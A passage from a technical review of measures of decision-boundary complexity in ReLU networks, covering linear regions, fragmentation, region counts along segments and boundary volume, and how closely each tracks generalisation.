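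Regions can also shift without such long training. Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 64 units to tell malignant from benign breast tumours, using a data set of only 569 cases. They counted how many times units switched on or off along straight segments between pairs of test cases. After 300 epochs, the count had fallen by 24.1% between two malignant cases and 22.5% between two benign ones, but had risen by 18.6% between cases of different classes. These changes had the same direction in all 50 runs. On segments unrelated to the data, the count fell by only 4.3%. A segment between correctly classified cases of different classes must cross the decision boundary, so the rise fits the idea that regions gather there, although the counts do not show where on the segment the extra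 switches are.

### What local complexity limits

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, give a definition that is easier to analyse. They add Gaussian noise to every bias and ask how much border between linear regions there is, on average, per unit volume around a data point. For a single unit max(0, wx − b) with one input, the border is the point x = b/w. If b is noisy with density ρ, the density of the border at x is |w| ρ(wx). The formula for a whole network has the same form:

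local complexity ≈ Σ over units i of the average of ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ × ρᵢ(zᵢ(x)).

Here zᵢ(x) is the unit's input before the bias, ‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ is how fast it changes with x, and ρᵢ is the density of the unit's noisy bias, which is high when the unit is close to switching. The average is over the data and the noise, and excludes units that cannot affect the output at x. The formula requires only gradients at sampled points.

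Their theorems apply to fully connected ReLU networks with one output, and to data in a bounded part of input space. The first theorem connects local complexity to the local rank of a layer, which is the number of independent directions in which its features can change when the input moves slightly. If the gradients are bounded, a network whose layers all have low local rank must have low local complexity. In an artificial regression task with 100 inputs, local rank and local complexity fell together late in training, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.99 depending on the layer, but the relationship was less clear on MNIST.

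Another theorem concerns the average slope of the network's output at the data points:

average slope ≤ K × (local complexity + corrections) / (L × c).

L is the number of layers, c depends on the noise, and K is the largest factor by which the layers after any given layer can magnify a change. The corrections can be small in networks of reasonable width. Low local complexity therefore forces the function to be flat around the data, but only if K does not grow too large. In an MNIST network with standard initial weights, the average slope rose late in training while local complexity fell, which Patel and Montúfar attribute to growth in K.

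They prove that a small enough average slope rules out adversarial examples near a point, but only for networks with a single input. For larger networks, they argue that small gradients make it harder for methods such as PGD to find adversarial examples. An attack can fail because it has no useful gradient to follow, even when adversarial examples exist, so this difficulty alone does not show that flatter networks are more robust.

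Patel and Montúfar also derive an upper bound on local complexity that grows with the size of the weights, which could explain why weight decay lowers it. In their MNIST runs, a quantity based on the strength of weight decay accounted for about 70% of the variation in final local complexity. They state the bound in terms of the smallest weights that could compute the same function, but their argument supports it only for the network's actual weights. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function unchanged, but the fixed noise then moves the unit's border only a tenth as far, which can change the local complexity. Their version of local complexity therefore fails the invariance test, while the corner-counting estimate is unaffected by this rescaling because it uses only signs. None of these theorems bounds the error on unseen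 data, which Patel and Montúfar leave to future work.

### Networks trained without labels

If low region density were a general sign of good learning, it should be one under other training methods too. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares supervised training with self-supervised training, which uses no labels and teaches the network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Contrastive methods (SimCLR and MoCo in the table) also push the features of different images apart, while self-distillation methods (SimSiam and BYOL) do not. The paper counts the exact number of linear regions after 100 epochs on a two-dimensional slice of input space through three images from different classes. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

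| Method | MNIST regions | MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 12,817 | 88.0% | 78,178 | 80.1% |
| Triplet loss (supervised) | 7,365 | 85.3% | 41,413 | 82.0% |
| SupCon (supervised) | 11,349 | 85.6% | 40,988 | 80.7% |
| SimCLR | 4,297 | 83.5% | 8,080 | 75.7% |
| MoCo | 8,731 | 66.4% | 35,996 | 70.9% |
| SimSiam | 3,653 | 79.2% | 10,731 | 75.2% |
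| BYOL | 3,730 | 67.7% | 20,946 | 76.4% |

Muthivhi and van Zyl conclude that self-supervised networks need substantially fewer regions than supervised ones for comparable accuracy. Their strongest example is on MNIST, where self-supervised SimCLR has 4,297 regions and 83.5% accuracy, while supervised SupCon has about 7,200 regions and 83.7% accuracy. But every supervised network in their table is more accurate than every self-supervised one, and the most accurate network on MNIST also has the most regions. MoCo, a self-supervised method, has many regions but low accuracy. The region count reflects the training method more than it predicts accuracy. The networks are also small, and their accuracy is low for MNIST.

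With SupCon, the number of linear regions rose by 137% on MNIST and 63% on Fashion-MNIST in the first ten epochs, then declined slightly. The self-supervised networks lost regions early on. After that, the contrastive ones gained regions steadily, while SimSiam and BYOL gained a few before their regions slowly merged.

A fall in the number of regions can be a bad sign. Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component of SimSiam that prevents collapse, a failure in which the network gives nearly the same features to every image. By about step 150, only about 5% of the initial regions were left. The spread of the features, a common warning sign, did not begin its steady decline until step 400. The region count therefore gave an earlier warning that the network was learning almost nothing.

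### Straight boundaries in feature space

An earlier result seems to show that the boundary itself becomes simple. In *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, Yao (2022) trained VGG19, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 until it classified every training image correctly and scored above 93% on test images. Yao then took the 512 features that the last layer receives for each training image of a cat or dog, and projected them onto the two directions in which they varied most. To colour a point in this plane, Yao averaged the original features of the nearest training images and fed the average to the last layer.

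When accuracy was already above 99%, the picture had blurred, irregular areas where the cat and dog classes overlapped. By the end of training, the boundary between the two classes was nearly straight. Yao concluded that complex boundary structure appears late in training and then vanishes.

The projection makes this hard to interpret. VGG19's last layer is linear, so the cat–dog boundary in the full 512-dimensional feature space is a flat hyperplane throughout training. The irregular areas probably arose because cats and dogs that were close together in the projection lay on different sides of the hyperplane. The arrangement of the images changed during training, and the earlier layers eventually separated the two classes cleanly. In pixel space, the boundary consists of all the images that those layers map onto the hyperplane, and this set can be as complex as the function the layers compute.

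Yao also found that the fully trained network's boundary did not help explain test errors, because it separated every pair of classes equally well, but that boundaries from earlier in training were more informative. At 99.87% training accuracy, the cat–dog boundary was the most crowded of the pairs involving cats that Yao plotted, and the fully trained network confused cats and dogs more often than any other pair on test images.

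### Fewer regions near the data, the same boundary

A boundary that is straight in feature space can therefore still have many linear regions around it in pixel space. The growth in regions under supervised training also does not contradict Humayun and colleagues, because a slice through images of several classes includes the space between them, where regions are expected to collect.

A small example shows why thinning near the data says little about the boundary. Suppose one class lies along the line x₁ = −1 in the plane and the other along x₁ = 1, and a network with two hidden units computes

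f(x) = max(0, x₁/d + 1) − max(0, x₁/d − 1) − 1.

The output is −1 to the left of x₁ = −d, rises linearly to 1 at x₁ = d, and stays there. The borders between linear regions are the lines x₁ = −d and x₁ = d, and the decision boundary is x₁ = 0. A neighbourhood of radius 0.1 around any data point contains one border when d = 1.05 but none when d = 0.1, because both borders have moved towards the decision boundary. Local complexity has dropped to zero, yet the decision boundary is the same straight line at the same distance from the data. For an attacker, the only change is that the gradient at the data points is now zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

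In this example, the region borders run parallel to the decision boundary. If the borders cross the decision boundary instead, it can bend at each crossing, and regions that gather there can give it more flat pieces than before. Humayun and colleagues counted regions near the decision boundary but not its flat pieces, so we cannot use their counts to distinguish a steeper boundary from a more intricate one.

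## Counting decision regions on lines and planes through the data

A decision region is a connected part of input space in which the network predicts one label. A boundary that folds back and forth or cuts out small islands creates more of these regions. Unlike linear regions, which depend on the network's formula, decision regions depend only on its predicted labels. Nobody can count them all in a space of 3,072 pixel values, so researchers choose a line or plane through a few training images and count the regions on it. This needs only the network's predictions at sampled points, and the count passes the invariance test.

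### Fragmentation and double descent

Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) introduced the first such measure, the fragmentation score, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* They pick three training images at random, take the plane through them and record the network's predicted label at a grid of points around the images. Each connected patch with one label counts as a region. The score is the average number of regions over 1,000 such planes.

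Using planes that pass through real images matters, because the regions were large and nearly featureless on planes through images with shuffled pixels. Somepalli and colleagues also proved that a network whose output changes slowly enough with its input gives almost the same output over most of the space of possible images. Most of that space looks like static, so a randomly placed plane would reveal little about the boundary between cats and dogs.

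They used the score to study double descent. In the classical picture, a model's test error first falls as the model grows, because it can express more of the real pattern, and then rises as it begins to fit noise. In double descent, the error falls a second time as the model grows further. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can first fit the whole training set. According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the few solutions that exist at the threshold are unusually sensitive to noise in the data, while larger models have many solutions. Not every network shows the peak. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that it was larger when some training labels were wrong.

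Somepalli and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, with the width setting k ranging from 1 to the usual 64. In one set of runs, they gave 20% of the training images a random incorrect label. Test error in these runs had a minimum at k = 4, peaked at k = 10 and then fell. The fragmentation score also peaked sharply near k = 10. In pictures of the planes, the regions were smooth in narrow and wide networks but broke into many small patches near the threshold. With clean labels, fragmentation had a smaller peak at about k = 7, although the test error showed no clear double descent.

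Wrong labels could raise the count because a network that fits a mislabelled image needs a region with the wrong label around it. The network may also add regions that it doesn't need to fit any image. The wide networks fitted almost all the mislabelled images with fewer regions than the networks at the threshold had, so most of the extra regions at the threshold weren't needed for fitting. Somepalli and colleagues also measured how far one can move from an image in a random direction before the predicted label changes. Beyond k = 10, this distance grew with width even for mislabelled images, while test error fell. The second descent therefore can't come from shrinking the regions around mislabelled images.

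Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, repeated the experiment with smaller convolutional networks, 10% random labels and planes through three images of the same class. Fragmentation again followed test error closely as width changed, and it was higher with corrupted labels than with clean ones, so it passes at least a mild version of the random-label test. They also found that large weights alone did not explain the peak, since most of the weight sizes they measured changed smoothly with width. Only the average weight in the first two layers rose around the same point.

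### From planes to line segments

Li and colleagues extended the idea to subspaces of any dimension. Their region count is the average number of decision regions on the segment between two random training points, inside the triangle formed by three, or inside the convex hull of more. For most of their results, they use segments, placing 200 evenly spaced points on each, counting the runs of points with the same predicted label, and averaging over 100 segments.

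On a segment, the number of regions is one more than the number of times the label changes. The earlier network with one input has an output that crosses zero at x = 1, 3 and 5. If two training points lie at x = 0 and x = 6, the label between them is negative up to 1, positive up to 3, negative up to 5 and positive after that, which makes four regions. If the network's output is 2 lower everywhere, the only crossing is at x = 7, beyond the end of the segment, and the count is one. The method can miss a region narrower than the grid spacing, which is about 0.03 in this example, but such regions seem to be rare. In a check by Li and colleagues, the average count rose only from 2.74 with 50 grid points to 2.78 with 500.

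Several regions on a segment can belong to one region in the full space, just as a straight line can cross both arms of a horseshoe. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) reports evidence from sampled points that each full region of an image classifier is connected and that any loop in it can shrink to a point within it. The region count is therefore better understood as a measure of how much the boundary folds between training points than as a count of separate regions in the full space.

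The average count also has a minimum once a network fits its training data. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 are equally common, so about 90% of random pairs of images belong to different classes, and the segment between them must cross at least two regions. The other segments cross at least one, so the average is at least 1.9. Li and colleagues report counts a little above three for ResNet-18, which amounts to only one or two unnecessary label changes per segment.

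Such folds could plausibly cause errors on new images. *Neural Expansion* (2026) tracks a fully connected network's predicted class along lines from a training image to a test image of the same class. In the plotted examples where the prediction changed before the line reached the test image, it changed several times.

### How closely the count follows the gap

Li and colleagues trained nine architectures with all 27 combinations of three learning rates (0.1, 0.01 and 0.001), three batch sizes (256, 512 and 1,024) and three strengths of weight decay. The learning rate is the size of each training step, and the batch size is the number of examples used to compute it. They trained each combination from three random starting points and averaged the results. For ResNet18, EfficientNetB0 and SENet18 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the region count and the generalisation gap was 0.98 within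 each architecture and 0.93 when they pooled all three. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch gave fewer regions and a smaller gap.

The correlation stayed high when the data, the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) or the way of choosing lines changed. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations among the nine architectures.

| Data and method | Correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
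| CIFAR-10, segments | 0.94–0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, segments | 0.84–0.98 |
| ImageNet, segments | 0.78–0.97 |
| CIFAR-10, subspaces of 2 to 5 dimensions | 0.84–0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, two other optimisers | 0.78–0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, lines from a training image in a random direction | 0.78–0.99 |

These correlations are very strong for a measure that needs only 100 segments. However, the CIFAR-10 networks behind the main result generalised poorly. Li and colleagues trained them without the standard random cropping and flipping of images, and the average gap between training and test accuracy for ResNet18 was about 32 percentage points. Somepalli and colleagues used both and reached 95.3% test accuracy with the same architecture, so their gap was under five points. Li and colleagues did crop and flip the images on ImageNet, where the correlation was lower than on CIFAR-10 for all nine architectures.

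The count also has no common scale. Its average ranged from about 2 to 20 across architectures, so a count of five could be high for one and low for another. Somepalli and colleagues had already noticed that fully connected networks have much more fragmented regions than other types.

### Why large steps might produce fewer regions

To explain the effect of the learning rate, Li and colleagues proved a theorem about a simple two-class network,

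f(x) = a₁ max(0, w₁·x) + … + a_p max(0, w_p·x).

It has p hidden units without biases. Training adjusts the weights wᵢ, while each output weight aᵢ stays fixed at +1 or −1. The loss is half the squared error, averaged over N training points x₁, …, x_N, each of length at least r. If η is the learning rate, the theorem states that late in training

average region count between two training points = O(N / (r²η)),

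where O(…) means "at most a constant times". A larger learning rate therefore gives a lower limit on the count.

The proof starts by relating regions to active units. Write A(x) for the number of units that are active, meaning that they have a positive input, at the point x. Along a segment, the input to each unit is a linear function of position, so the unit can switch at most once. If s units switch, f consists of at most s + 1 straight pieces. Each piece crosses zero at most once, so there are at most s + 2 regions. A unit that switches is active at exactly one end of the segment, so s is no more than the total number of active units at the two ends. Hence

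regions between x and x′ ≤ A(x) + A(x′) + 2.

The next step relates the number of active units to sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights). Sharpness measures how strongly the loss curves in its most curved direction. For a single training point x, the Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue, which equals the squared length of the gradient of f(x) with respect to the weights. The part of the gradient for wᵢ is x or −x if unit i is active, and zero otherwise. The eigenvalue is therefore A(x)‖x‖², which is at least r²A(x).

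The Hessian of the full loss is the average of these N matrices. None of them has a negative eigenvalue, so the sharpness is at least 1/N times the largest eigenvalue of any one of them, and so at least 1/N times the average of their largest eigenvalues. This gives

sharpness ≥ (r²/N²) × [A(x₁) + … + A(x_N)].

Averaging the first inequality over all pairs of training points and substituting the second gives

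average region count ≤ 2N × sharpness / r² + 2.

Finally, Li and colleagues limit the sharpness by assuming that training has reached the edge of stability, which Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) described in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. They trained networks by gradient descent on the whole training set at every step. The sharpness usually rose to about 2/η and then stayed close to that value, while the loss fluctuated but kept falling over longer periods.

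A loss with a single weight shows where 2/η comes from. If the loss is ½aw², its second derivative is a, and one step of gradient descent changes w to (1 − ηa)w. When a is 20 and η is 0.09, each step multiplies w by −0.8, so w swings across the minimum and gets closer to it. When η is 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and the swings grow. The swings change from shrinking to growing at a = 2/η. In a real network, the swings become large but do not usually grow without limit, because they push the weights towards places where the loss is less curved.

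With a sharpness of 2/η, the limit on the average region count becomes 4N/(r²η) + 2, which is the theorem.

### What the theorem leaves out

The limit becomes weaker as the training set grows, although more data usually helps a network to generalise. The extra factor of N comes from the second step, which allows for the worst case, where each training point makes the loss curve in a different direction. If all N gradients pointed the same way, the factor would disappear. Li and colleagues note that the factor is necessary for some data. If N training points lie along a line with alternating labels, any network that fits them must change its predicted label between each pair of neighbours, and the average region count is roughly N/3. They conjecture that a tighter limit is possible for data with more structure.

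For CIFAR-10, the limit is far above the measured counts. N is 50,000, and r² is at most 3,072 if pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the limit is more than 650 regions per segment at a learning rate of 0.1 and more than 65,000 at 0.001. The measured averages were between about 2 and 20 for all architectures and settings, though the comparison is rough because the image networks differ from the one in the theorem. The theorem gives a reason to expect the count to fall as the learning rate rises, but it doesn't explain how large the differences are.

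The experiments also used small batches, for which sharpness behaves differently. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient then settles at 2/η, while the ordinary sharpness is generally lower. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain that the sharpness falls further below 2/η as the batch shrinks because noise in the gradient makes the swings larger, and larger swings push the sharpness down. Lower sharpness doesn't weaken the argument, which requires only an upper limit, and it is consistent with the finding that smaller batches gave fewer regions.

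A changing learning rate causes more trouble. Li and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate η during training, which raises the theorem's limit. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness began to rise again as soon as they cut the learning rate. The limit is therefore weakest at the end of training, when the correlation with the gap was strongest.

A limit on active units does not guarantee low error either. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, trained two-layer ReLU networks to predict a number from ten inputs, using 512 noisy examples. With a large learning rate (η = 0.9), each hidden unit was active on no more than about 10% of the examples, but its weights stayed large, and the network overfitted. Its mean squared error was about 1.1, compared with 0.055 for a network trained with a small learning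 rate and weight decay. The first network's sharpness stayed near 2/η because each unit responded to only a few examples. A related paper, *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* by Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), proves that when all the inputs lie on a sphere, a network can fit the training data perfectly and still have a sharpness below 2/η.

When the data lie on a sphere, a network can memorise random labels with very few regions on each segment between training points. One construction uses a hidden unit for each training point, with a bias chosen so that the unit is active only in a small cap around that point. The output weights can then fit any labels. If the output is slightly positive everywhere else, a segment has one region between two positive points, two between points of opposite label, and three between two negative points. With equal numbers of positive and negative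 labels, the average is two, which is half a region above the minimum for any network that fits the data. A low region count therefore does not guarantee good prediction, although the two often occur together in trained image networks.

### The same count with different gaps

Li and colleagues also tracked the region count of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 during training. For each stage, the table gives averages over their combinations of settings and the correlation between the count and the gap across those settings.

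| Epoch | Gap (percentage points) | Region count | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.13 | – |
| 20 | 11.2 | 3.14 | −0.53 |
| 40 | 7.3 | 3.02 | −0.29 |
| 60 | 18.2 | 3.10 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 26.7 | 3.22 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 30.4 | 3.25 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 31.6 | 3.26 | 0.98 |

At epoch 20, the settings with more regions tended to have smaller gaps, the opposite of the final result. Li and colleagues conclude from the rising correlation that the relationship develops during training and is absent in an untrained network. The reversal may occur because some settings fit the training data faster than others. A slow setting has a small gap early on because its training error is still high, regardless of its boundary. Once all the networks fit the training data, the gap equals the test error.

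The averages are harder to reconcile with the idea that the number of regions determines the gap. Between epochs 20 and 200, the gap almost tripled, but the average number of regions between training images rose by only 0.12, or 4%. Such a small change is also hard to measure. When Li and colleagues tested their sampling, the average rose by 0.22 when they used 100 segments instead of 50, and another of their tests, apparently on the same set of networks, gave an average of 3.56 instead of 3.26.

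Mouton and colleagues had a more favourable result during training. Fragmentation followed the validation error after the first epoch and separated networks trained on clean labels from those trained on corrupted ones. However, they compared fragmentation with the validation error, not the generalisation gap, which can grow while the error falls.

Randomly cropping and flipping the training images lowered the region count somewhat, but mainly it made the generalisation gap much smaller for networks with the same count. The count and the gap remained highly correlated across settings, but this change is further evidence that the count alone does not determine the gap. Cropping and flipping must improve prediction largely in some way that the region count does not measure.

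Mixup, another way of altering the training data, lowered both the region count and the gap. It trains the network on weighted averages of two images, with their labels averaged in the same proportions. Because these averages lie on the segments where Li and colleagues count regions, a lower count there is expected and is weak evidence that the rest of the boundary became simpler.

Somepalli and colleagues had seen little effect of mixup on decision regions. In their pictures of ResNet-18, the regions looked almost the same with and without it, and the two versions gave the same label at 77% of the sampled points. Two ordinary runs from different starting weights agreed at 84%, so mixup may have had some effect. Their result is compatible with mixup lowering the number of regions, because removing a few small regions changes the label at very few points.

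The region count is useful for comparing settings when all else is equal, meaning that the networks share an architecture and a way of altering the images, and have finished training. Under those conditions, the run with fewer regions will probably have the smaller gap. We can't infer the error from a count of 3.2 alone, since networks with counts close to that had an average gap of 11 points at one stage and 32 at another. The correlation also doesn't show that removing regions would reduce the error, because the learning rate affects both and may improve prediction through some other change in the network.

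### Comparing more varied networks

Mouton and colleagues tested fragmentation on a more varied collection of networks, the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning benchmark. It has eight groups of convolutional networks, with one data set per group, and the task is to rank the networks in each group by their generalisation gap without using test data. Mouton and colleagues scored each ranking with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when the ranking matches the true order and −1 when it is the reverse.

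The scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.83. In seven of the eight groups the correlation was positive, but in four of those seven it was between 0.30 and 0.59. Kendall's measure often gives lower values than ordinary correlation on the same data, so these scores are not directly comparable with the 0.98 of Li and colleagues. Still, a negative score in one group means that the networks with more regions there tended to have the smaller gaps. (How well measures of this kind hold up in general is a wider question.)

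Part of the weakness may come from counting small regions the same as large ones. Mouton and colleagues also measured the share of each plane that the network assigned to classes other than those of the three training images. Across the four groups that the benchmark reserves for final testing, this share had an average correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for the number of regions. In the group where the number of regions had a correlation of −0.23, the share had a correlation of 0.02, which is no better than a random ranking.

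## Estimating the boundary's area, curvature and distance from sampled points

Counts of pieces or regions give a tiny fold in the boundary the same weight as a large one. Measuring the boundary's area, curvature or distance from the data avoids this problem, but nobody can compute these quantities exactly in a space of thousands of pixel values. Researchers instead estimate them from points they find on or near the boundary. The quantities depend only on where the boundary and the data lie, so they pass the invariance test, but some estimation methods use the network's gradients and can fail for numerical reasons.

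### Finding points on the boundary

The simplest method starts with two training points that the network puts in different classes, so the segment between them must cross the boundary. A binary search checks the label at the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. Ten halvings locate a crossing to within a thousandth of the segment's length.

The search finds only one crossing, even if there are several. In the earlier network with one input, the output crosses zero at x = 1, 3 and 5. A search between x = 0 and x = 7 finds a negative output at the midpoint, 3.5. It therefore discards the left half, with the crossings at 1 and 3, and converges to 5. Points found this way give less information than the region count about how often the boundary folds.

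Only a minority of lines between images seem to cross the boundary more than once. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, plotted a network's output along lines between CIFAR-10 images of ships and planes. Most lines crossed the boundary once, but some crossed it several times, more often between test images than between training images. Lines between two correctly classified test images of ships left the ship region in 11% of cases. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, found a similar pattern on ImageNet, where about 80% of the segments between two images with the same predicted label stayed within that label's region.

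### An entropy score for boundary points

Guan and Loew (2020), in *Analysis of Generalizability of Deep Neural Networks*, turned such points into a complexity score. They apply principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions in which a set of points varies most. Each direction has an eigenvalue, the variance of the points along it. If there are n directions and pᵢ is the i-th eigenvalue's share of the total, the score is the normalised entropy of these shares:

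score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ) / log n.

The score is 0 if all the points lie on one line and 1 if they vary equally in every direction. In the plane, points that vary nine times as much in one direction as in the other have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a score of 0.47.

A circular boundary scores 1 whether it is smooth or jagged, so Guan and Loew usually compute the score for short sections of the boundary. They choose a training point from each class, find the nearest neighbours of one of them within its own class, and search for the boundary along the segments from the other point to each of these. They repeat this thousands of times for each network. The table gives the median scores for two data sets, one with 30 measurements per breast tumour and the other with 2,880 photographs of cats and dogs.

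| Data | Network | Test accuracy | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | Three small layers with dropout | 97.0% | 0.057 |
| Tumours | One layer of 1,000 units | 92.1% | 0.079 |
| Cats and dogs | Three convolutional layers with dropout | 73.0% | 0.873 |
| Cats and dogs | One convolutional layer | 62.6% | 0.889 |
| Cats and dogs | No convolutional layers | 58.3% | 0.897 |

On both data sets, networks with lower scores had higher test accuracy. For the photographs, the order of the three networks stayed the same when Guan and Loew changed the number of neighbours from 3 to 30. They conclude that networks with simpler boundaries generalise better.

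Five networks are too few to support this. The three cat-and-dog networks have different architectures, and convolutional layers suit images, so the first network would probably be the most accurate whatever the shape of its boundary. A meaningless score would have a one-in-six chance of ranking three networks correctly. A statistical test showed that the scores differed by more than chance, but it compared thousands of scores from the same few networks, so it can't show whether the relationship would hold for other networks.

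The score can also misrepresent a boundary's complexity. Guan and Loew acknowledge that the sampled points can lie along a straight line even when the boundary zigzags between them, so an intricate boundary can get a low score. A flat boundary, the simplest kind, can also get a high score. In 30 dimensions, points on a flat boundary can vary in 29 directions. If they vary equally in all 29, the score is log 29 / log 30, or 0.99.

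The training data also affect the score. Suppose every search from a point a towards a training point of the other class meets the boundary at the same fraction of the way. The boundary points then form a smaller copy of those training points, and the score depends only on those training points. This helps to explain why the tumour and photograph scores are so far apart. Guan and Loew say that the score is meaningless for a single network and can't be compared across data sets.

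Alexiev (2020), in *Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure*, compared the boundary with the data instead of assuming that simpler is better. Alexiev counted the pairs of points from different classes that lie within a distance r of each other. For points along a line, such a count grows in proportion to r, and for points on a surface, in proportion to r², so the exponent acts as a dimension. Alexiev calculated it once from the training images and their true labels, and once with added mixup averages of those images and the network's own labels. The measure is the distance of the ratio of these two dimensions from 1, so a value near 0 should mean that the boundary is as intricate as the data require. On two groups of networks from the Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning competition, it beat a simple baseline on one and lost on the other. Alexiev calls it uncompetitive and suspects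 that its variance is large. (Most work on fractal dimension and generalisation, including the studies that Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) re-examined in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, concerns the path of the weights during training, not the boundary.)

### Area from the volume of a thin tube

A ragged boundary has more area than a smooth one in the same part of the input space. In n dimensions, "area" means the boundary's (n − 1)-dimensional volume. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates this area from a tube around the boundary, which is the set of all inputs within a small distance ε of the boundary.

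If the boundary is a sphere of radius R in ordinary space, the tube is the shell between the radii R − ε and R + ε. Its volume is

(4/3)π[(R + ε)³ − (R − ε)³] = 2ε × 4πR² + (8/3)πε³.

The first term is the shell's thickness times the sphere's area. When ε is a tenth of R, the second term is only a third of one percent of the first. In 1939 the mathematician Hermann Weyl proved a general formula of this kind. For a smooth boundary in any number of dimensions,

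tube volume = 2ε × (area + k₂ε²/3 + k₄ε⁴/15 + …),

where k₂, k₄ and so on depend on how the boundary curves. As ε shrinks, the curvature terms vanish and the volume becomes proportional to the area. Two networks measured with the same small ε can therefore be ranked by their tube volumes.

Weyl's formula assumes that the tube does not overlap itself. Where the boundary folds so tightly that two sheets are less than 2ε apart, their tubes overlap and the estimate is too low. The formula also assumes a smooth surface. The boundary of a ReLU network has creases, but Burfitt and colleagues expect it to approximate a smooth surface.

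They estimate the volume by Monte Carlo, drawing random points from a chosen part of the input space and recording the share that falls inside the tube. The error depends on the number of points, not on the dimension of the space. With the 100,000 points they used, the chance that the share is off by more than 0.01 is at most about two in a billion.

To check whether a point is in the tube, they use a fast attack that moves every input value up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. If the label changes, the boundary is nearby, but the attack can miss it, so the estimate is a lower limit. Burfitt and colleagues found that the attack became much less effective when they trained networks far beyond the lowest test loss, because many gradients away from the boundary rounded to zero. Van den Beemt and colleagues had earlier traced false robustness to the same kind of numerical failure.

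The attack limits the change in each pixel, while Weyl's formula uses straight-line distance. Burfitt and colleagues prove that the ratio of straight-line distance to per-pixel distance is almost constant for randomly oriented flat boundaries in high dimensions, so switching between the two distances should only rescale the results for such boundaries. Training does not orient boundaries at random, though, and the ratio is smaller for a boundary that depends on only a few pixels. This could account for some of the differences between networks.

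Measuring the whole space of possible images gave noisy results, which Burfitt and colleagues left out. They report measurements in two smaller regions:

- **Near the data:** a box around each training image, in which every pixel value can change by up to 0.2 (0.05 for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10).
- **Between classes:** boxes of the same size around 10,000 boundary points, found by binary search between training images of different classes.

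The boxes between classes all contain some of the boundary, so the volume in them mainly reflects how much the boundary twists. The volume near the data also reflects distance, because less of the boundary lies inside the boxes if it moves away from the images without changing shape. The search for differently labelled points by Arpit and colleagues had the same ambiguity.

### What dropout did to the volume

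Burfitt and colleagues then varied the share of units that dropout silenced in the last hidden layer during training, from none to half. They trained ten networks from different starting points at each dropout rate. In the table, SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and networks without a named optimiser used Adam.

| Network and data | Best dropout rate | Volume near the data | Volume between classes |
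|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST, SGD | Highest tried | Falls throughout | Rises |
| Convolutional, MNIST, Adam | About 0.4 | Lowest at 0.3 | Rises |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 0.3–0.4 | Lowest near 0.3 | Rises slightly |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.3–0.5 | Lowest at 0.2–0.3 | Rises slightly, with noise |
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | About 0.1 | Lowest at 0.1–0.15 | Falls |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | About 0.1 | Lowest at 0.1–0.15 | Rises |
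| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | Near the peak in volume between classes | Falls throughout | Rises, then falls |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Three small peaks, near 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35 | Rises and falls repeatedly | Lowest at the three peaks |

Burfitt and colleagues write in their abstract that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy in convolutional networks, and that smoother boundaries lead to better performance. Their results roughly support this near the data, where the volume was lowest at or just below the most accurate dropout rate. Between classes, however, the volume tended to rise with dropout while accuracy was also rising, which is the opposite of the claim. For the convolutional networks trained on MNIST with SGD, both trends continued over the whole range of dropout rates, so the most accurate networks had the smallest boundary volume near the data and the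 largest between classes.

The result near the data has other possible explanations. Dropout may have pushed the boundary away from the training images instead of smoothing it. In all the convolutional experiments, Burfitt and colleagues trained networks with higher dropout rates for longer, because they took longer to fit the data. With SGD on MNIST, training lasted 200 epochs without dropout and 450 at a rate of 0.5, so the results do not separate the effect of dropout from that of longer training.

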